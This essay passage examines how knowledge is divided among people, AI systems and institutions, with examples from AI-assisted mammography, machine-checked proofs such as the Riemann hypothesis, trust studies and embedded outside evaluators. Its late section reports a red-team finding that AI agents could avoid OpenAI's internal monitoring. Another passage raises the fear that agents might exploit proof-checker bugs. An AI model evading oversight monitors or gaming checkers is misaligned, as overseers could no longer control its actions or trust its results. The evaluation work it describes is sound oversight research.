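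The reply holds for the mammogram classifier in some situations but not others. If the classifier stops working for a day, the hospital can postpone most screening, so not every radiologist has to be able to manage without it. But if it begins to miss cancers after the hospital installs a new scanner, it will still return scores, and nobody will know to postpone screening. To discover the problem before the missed cancers cause symptoms, somebody has to reread a sample of the scans the classifier cleared and be skilled enough to see what it missed.

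## Who should know what when machines find the answers?

Suppose the hospital does buy a new scanner and the classifier begins to miss cancers. The hospital's managers know that they changed the scanner. The developer knows which scanners supplied the training data, and the radiologist who rereads a sample of cleared scans knows that two of them contain tumours. Even if all of them are good at their jobs, the misses could go on for a year, because nobody has all three facts. So people who divide epistemic labour have to settle who needs to know what, and who has to tell whom. Choosing between subordination, complementarity and mutual dependence doesn't settle this. For example, a rule that gives the radiologist the last word doesn't specify what she has to know to use it well.

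### One scan, six roles

Nobody involved in a mammogram needs to understand everything about it. A reasonable rule is that each person has to know whatever bears on the decisions only they can make, and can leave the rest to others if they know who those others are. For the mammogram classifier, the division is roughly as follows.

| Role | Has to know | Can leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | That software helped to read her scan, how often a clear result is wrong, which symptoms need attention anyway, and whom to ask | How the classifier works, and whether another product is better |
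| Radiologist | What the classifier takes in, which patients and cancers it handles badly, and how often she has been right to override it | How the developers trained it, and how to run a trial of it |
| Hospital | How well it works on this hospital's patients and scanners, what has changed since the last test, and who rereads the scans it cleared | How to build or repair it |
| Developer | Where the labels came from, which patients the test data left out, and what each update changed | The circumstances and wishes of individual patients |
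| Outside evaluator | How the developer chose its tests, what the unpublished results were, and how the system does on cases the developer never saw | Whether this hospital should buy it |
| Regulator | Whether the evidence covers the uses the developer advertises, and whether similar failures are turning up in several hospitals | Repeating every test, if competent evaluators with no stake in the result have done so |

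The patient should know that a clear result doesn't prove she is healthy, because she decides whether to see a doctor about a lump that appears three months later. Few women in the Swedish screening trial had a cancer diagnosed between screenings, but a woman who thinks a clear result rules out cancer may wait too long. The patient can't check the reading herself, and learning how neural networks work wouldn't help her.

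The radiologist can't find out on her own how often her overrides are right, because the outcomes arrive years later and often at another hospital. Her hospital has to collect them and show her. The regulator can notice patterns that no single hospital can. Three more missed cancers than usual at one hospital could be bad luck, but the same increase at each of forty hospitals would suggest a fault in the classifier. Only someone who receives reports from all forty could see that increase.

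Several entries in the table are useful only if somebody passes them on. The developer's list of untested scanners, for example, protects nobody if the hospital's purchasing department never sees it. The hospital's contract with the developer could therefore require the hospital to report new equipment and the developer to report updates, and name a person responsible on each side. This would also partly meet Koskinen's demand that somebody be accountable.

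### When the expert depends on a machine too

The patient now depends on a radiologist who in turn depends on a classifier and its developers. When radiologists read scans unaided, a radiologist's training and reputation were good evidence of the quality of the reading. They are weaker evidence if much of the accuracy comes from the classifier and from how well the hospital monitors it. But the patient never meets the developers, so she may still judge the whole arrangement by the hospital staff she meets.

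Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, tested this with 157 people who played students planning their courses with an advisor and could not check the advice. For about half of them, the student chose an invalid course and the advisor missed it. Depending on the version, the advisor then found the mistake by consulting a rule book, the advisor asked an AI assistant to check the choice, or an AI assistant monitoring the conversation flagged the mistake automatically. Everyone ended up with a correct schedule.

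Participants who had seen a mistake thought less of the advisor on every measure, even though the mistake had done no harm. When there was no AI, their willingness to use the advisor again was 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 6.4 among participants who had seen no mistake. The ratings were 4.9 and 6.1 when the advisor had consulted the assistant, and 5.3 and 5.9 when the assistant had monitored automatically. AI may have reduced this drop, but with fewer than 30 people in each version, the differences between arrangements could be due to chance. People who had seen the assistant catch a mistake did not trust it detectably more than people who had seen it find nothing to correct.

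Participants had reason to think less of the advisor, since missing an invalid course is evidence of carelessness. They had less reason to give the advisor and assistant lower ratings as a team, as they did on two of three measures, because the team had just shown that it could recover from a mistake. Kim and colleagues conclude that people hold the human expert responsible even when AI shapes the result, but they inferred this from the ratings and did not ask participants who was responsible. Because the assistant was always right, the experiment can't show how people react when an AI wrongly "corrects" an expert.

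In a second experiment, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine that they were patients while they watched a video of a technician scanning a leg for blood clots. The technician either made errors at two points or made none, and again every scan ended well. The researchers then combined the results with those from the first experiment. Errors lowered people's opinion of the human expert in both settings but had no detectable effect on their trust in the AI. The way AI was used affected how expert the technician seemed, but not how expert the advisor seemed. The table gives average ratings of expertise on a scale from 1 to 7.

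| How the expert's work was checked | Course advisor | Ultrasound technician |
|---|---|---|
| The expert looked it up in a book | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| The expert asked the AI | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| The AI monitored automatically | 5.7 | 5.7 |

The technician's scanning was equally good or bad in all three arrangements, so the higher rating under automatic monitoring did not reflect greater skill. The experiment doesn't show what caused it, but patients may expect a medical professional to know the procedure, and somebody who stops to look something up or ask for help may seem unsure of it. If so, the chain gives technicians who want to seem competent a reason to avoid being seen to check, even though patients are safer when technicians check whenever they are in doubt. The participants were online volunteers who watched a simulation once, and patients who know their doctor may judge differently. Still,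 the results suggest that patients can't tell how reliable an AI-assisted service is by watching an expert, and that they need the hospital's figures for that.

### Knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why

Mathematicians have traditionally been able to escape such chains. De Toffoli and Duede point out in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word. In practice mathematicians trust one another about areas outside their expertise, but in principle anyone can check the proof.

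In the autumn of 2026, AI produced proofs that people could check only by machine. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the company formulated its results fully in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that many mathematicians considered the most important open problem in their field. The proof, which he found with Anthropic's model Claude, consisted of 17 million lines of Lean.

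A person can know that a theorem is true without knowing why. For example, the first n odd numbers always add up to n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. A few lines of algebra prove this. But somebody who draws one dot, then adds L-shaped borders of 3, 5 and 7 dots to make larger squares, can also see why it holds, and may start wondering what happens with triangles or cubes.

People can also prove the wrong thing. A computer will accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because no even prime is greater than 2 and so there are no exceptions. Someone who sees only that the proof passed might think it had established something about primes. So people who rely on a machine-checked theorem need to know that its formal statement means what they think it means.

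The evidence that the Riemann hypothesis is true is about as strong as evidence gets. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has survived an exhaustive check down to logic and the foundations of mathematics. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days just to read Alpöge's code. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code within about a day and got the same raw proof, which several independently written checking programs then accepted.

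Using several checkers matters because a single one might contain a bug. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people feared an AI agent might exploit one instead of finding a proof. He had not seen an agent do this unless somebody asked it to. But he and others wrote checkers that come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, as long as set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound. Two of these checked the Riemann proof.

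Human experts had to check the meaning of the formal statement. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Volunteers copied the statement into a separate file, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

Readers of OpenAI's October papers can't assume as much. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, warns that nobody has yet run such tests systematically on the October release. According to a passage from the post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon, 290 theorems came with Lean code, but in about 38 cases (13 per cent) the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture about algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only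 a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, but readers can easily take the presence of Lean code to mean that a computer has checked the paper.

Nobody can yet say why the Riemann hypothesis holds. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge published no explanation in ordinary language. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge admitted an earlier figure of 250,000 was a joke. This lack of understanding need not last, since human experts have unpacked an earlier AI proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports.

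People need to know different things about a machine's result, depending on how they use it. Many theorems in number theory begin with "if the Riemann hypothesis holds". If a machine proved the hypothesis, mathematicians could drop the "if" as long as they knew that the hypothesis was true and that the formal statement expressed it correctly. A mathematician who wanted to prove something similar about other functions would also like to know why it holds.

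De Toffoli and Duede think the lack of an explanation is a more serious problem. They argue that a proof should be intelligible and shareable, and that the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't qualify. They are right that an explanation would be valuable, but its absence gives no reason to doubt the theorem. By their own account, ordinary proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes, so the machine-checked proof is better evidence of truth than most published ones.

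People can also believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it. McBurnett downloaded OpenAI's formal proofs and checked their internal consistency, though he says he understood none of them. He had to trust the checking software, but not OpenAI's mathematicians.

### Will experts be worth more?

In the interview that Schliesser discusses, Terence Tao compared getting an answer from an AI to being dropped at a destination by helicopter. Mathematicians who make the journey on foot learn, partly from dead ends, which tools work and how different parts of mathematics connect. Tao developed this concern in a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians in the summer of 2026. The published version, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), divides problem solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, having other mathematicians digest and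 accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the field, where the result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof".

AI speeds up the first two stages far more than the others, so Tao expects proofs to accumulate faster than people can absorb them. Better AI writing may not solve this. Human authors tend to slow down, apologise or change notation at steps they find difficult, which alerts readers to pay attention. A very polished text presents hard and easy steps equally smoothly, so it may be hard to learn from even if it is pleasant to read.

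Tao suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they could give a clear, expert-level talk about it, and that a proof nobody can explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it. This is a sensible rule for journals, whose readers want to learn something, but it would be a poor one for announcing facts. Mathematicians whose work assumes the Riemann hypothesis would want to know that it is true even if nobody could explain the proof.

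Schliesser concludes that genuine expertise should become more economically valuable. At the frontier of research, an answer without steps people can follow is fragile, and somebody very skilled has to check it. As AI solves the easier problems, checking gets harder and fewer people know the surrounding field. Machines could do the checking, but they would be opaque too, and people would have to maintain and diagnose them. He compares this to a ruler who cannot oversee a whole nation and so appoints officials, whom he cannot oversee either.

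Mathematics has since provided a good counterexample to the step about machines: the proof checker. It applies fixed rules that people wrote, so it isn't opaque in the way a language model is, and in Breitner's case it comes with a proof that it works. Checking can end with the proof checker, however strange the method an AI used to find the proof.

AI also does much of the work of preparing proofs for the checker. Buzzard was translating a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean when an internal Anthropic model completed a version first, by an older route than his (Xena, *FLT*, 2026). Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers. The view that human checking will itself be automated has thus largely come true for the steps of a proof.

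The experts' remaining work differs from what Schliesser described. People still have to make sure that formal definitions mean what mathematicians intend, and mistakes there spread to everything built on them. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large, coordinated effort to formalise the subject, but fear that rushing it would do lasting damage. Checking definitions takes great expertise but perhaps not many experts, because everyone who uses the library can rely on a definition that a few specialists have vetted. Expertise could become more valuable in that a few people are indispensable, while most mathematicians find less demand for what they know. Schliesser leaves open whether experts will be able to capture the value they provide.

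AI may also take over much of the explaining, which Tao expects it to get better at. But a machine cannot understand a proof for a mathematician, so some people will have to learn mathematics if the aim is for people to understand it. They may not have to if the aim is only to get more theorems and applications. Tao argues that many applications become feasible only after people have digested the theory behind them, and that AI systems learned from the textbooks and theories that mathematicians built in this way. Both claims describe the past well. But a system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis might also be able to use it to prove further results that nobody understands, and it is too early to know how far mathematics can advance like this.

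For now, some leading mathematicians do the final check of AI-assisted work themselves. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, describes how Martin Hairer tries to find errors in AI-assisted text, traces its sources, rewrites it in his own words and discloses any AI help that affected the mathematics. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, uses AI to speed up routine work and checks its output independently.

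Schliesser's argument is stronger in medicine, which has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. A skilled rereader is very valuable there, provided the hospital has maintained enough of that skill.

### What developers know and outsiders don't

Readers can check a proof without knowing how the developer obtained it, but to judge how reliable an AI system is, they need to know about its failures too. Tao complains that companies announce successes and not failures, and frequently don't disclose how many attempts they made, how much people helped or how much computing power they used. If a company announces that its system solved 20 open problems, the proofs may all be correct, but somebody deciding whether to give the system a new problem would also want to know whether it had tried 25 problems or 2,500.

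Outsiders can partly make up for this by running their own tests. Tao cites First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute research problems they have solved but whose solutions have never appeared online. In its second round, experts refereed four AI systems' answers to ten such problems. Seven problems got at least one answer that needed no more than minor revisions, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars each. But outsiders can't run such tests on models that a company hasn't released, and the tests don't show how the company trains or monitors its models.

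In late 2026, the two best-known American developers gave some outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

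Access of this kind can reveal things that no outside test would. In METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), two researchers spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. They found several ways an agent could avoid the monitoring. They also found that, when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn from rewards.

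Unlike bank examiners, who work for a public authority that can demand records, these evaluators have access only because the companies agreed to it. They may never see a problem that lies just outside the agreed scope. Redactions can protect trade secrets and security, but readers can't judge what a missing passage would have told them, so it would help if evaluators could at least say whether a redaction affected their conclusions. For everyone else, an evaluator's report is still testimony that they can't check, just as a patient can't check her own mammogram. It is better testimony than the developer's own because the evaluator doesn't profit from the model in the same way.

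### Which tasks should people keep?

Some proposals reserve tasks for people because machines supposedly can't do them. *Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that language models are good at finding patterns and suggesting hypotheses, but that reflective control, roughly the ability to examine and govern one's own reasoning, remains distinctly human. It concludes that people should direct an inquiry and that an AI system should be a "Knowledge-Building Partner" that supports them without claiming any authority.

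This reason has quickly become less convincing. A system that finds a long proof has to notice when an approach is failing and drop it, so AI-found proofs count against this reason, as they did against the blanket denial that such systems understand anything. A chatbot may still judge its own answers about history or medicine poorly, but such limits depend on the task and the model, and people should test for them instead of assuming that only humans can reflect. The paper also holds that language models lack normative commitment, meaning that they don't stand behind what they produce as a person does. Better performance alone doesn't answer this objection, because it is about responsibility.

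In *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, which centres on responsibility, Rousse and Scapini (2026) expect experts to become orchestrators, who direct AI systems, judge the quality of work they might not have been able to do themselves, and answer for it when it goes wrong. They compare generative AI to an elevator that takes novices past the floors where people used to learn their trade. These novices can produce an expert's output but may lack an expert's sense of when something is wrong. Since AI may also remove the junior jobs in which people acquired that sense, they propose apprenticeships in which mentors use AI to build a beginner's judgement rather than replace it.

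Their case for keeping somebody answerable applies to current systems and would still apply to better ones. But as with human oversight, the person who is answerable need not be the one who judges quality. If a second AI system becomes better than any accountant at finding errors in AI-written accounts, an accountant could let it check the accounts and be answerable for having chosen and tested it.

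Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, mostly set conditions for AI systems to meet instead of reserving tasks for people. The team, largely from Google DeepMind, expects these systems to act as scientists, journalists, archivists and teachers with little human input, and warns that critical review by people could become obsolete. To deserve trust, the systems would have to demonstrate competence, make claims that others can test and behave in epistemically virtuous ways. Technical records would trace where information came from, and "knowledge sanctuaries" would protect people's resilience. This approach fits current capabilities better than a fixed list of human tasks. But if human review becomes obsolete, another machine or a developer with an interest in the answer will have to judge whether a system is competent.

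In practice, people don't follow any one of these schemes. Yang and Ma (2025), in *Classifying Epistemic Relationships in Human-AI Interaction*, interviewed 31 academics and found five kinds of relationship with AI: using it as an instrument, delegating to it under conditions, working with it as a partner, letting it displace their own authority, and refusing to use it for knowledge at all. The relationships changed with the context. A historian might reasonably let AI transcribe letters, argue with it about what the letters mean, and keep it away from a student's first essay. Which tasks she should keep for herself depends on whether she wants a result, an understanding of it, or a student who can do the work.

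Some decisions should stay with people, however skilled machines become. The 75-year-old with a small clot in his lung has to weigh the risk of a bigger clot against the risk of bleeding, and his bad experiences with blood thinners count because they are his. A system that knew his history might one day predict his choice more accurately than his doctor could, and the doctor might use the prediction to decide which options to explain first. If the patient then chose differently, the prediction would be wrong, so the doctor would have no reason to correct him.
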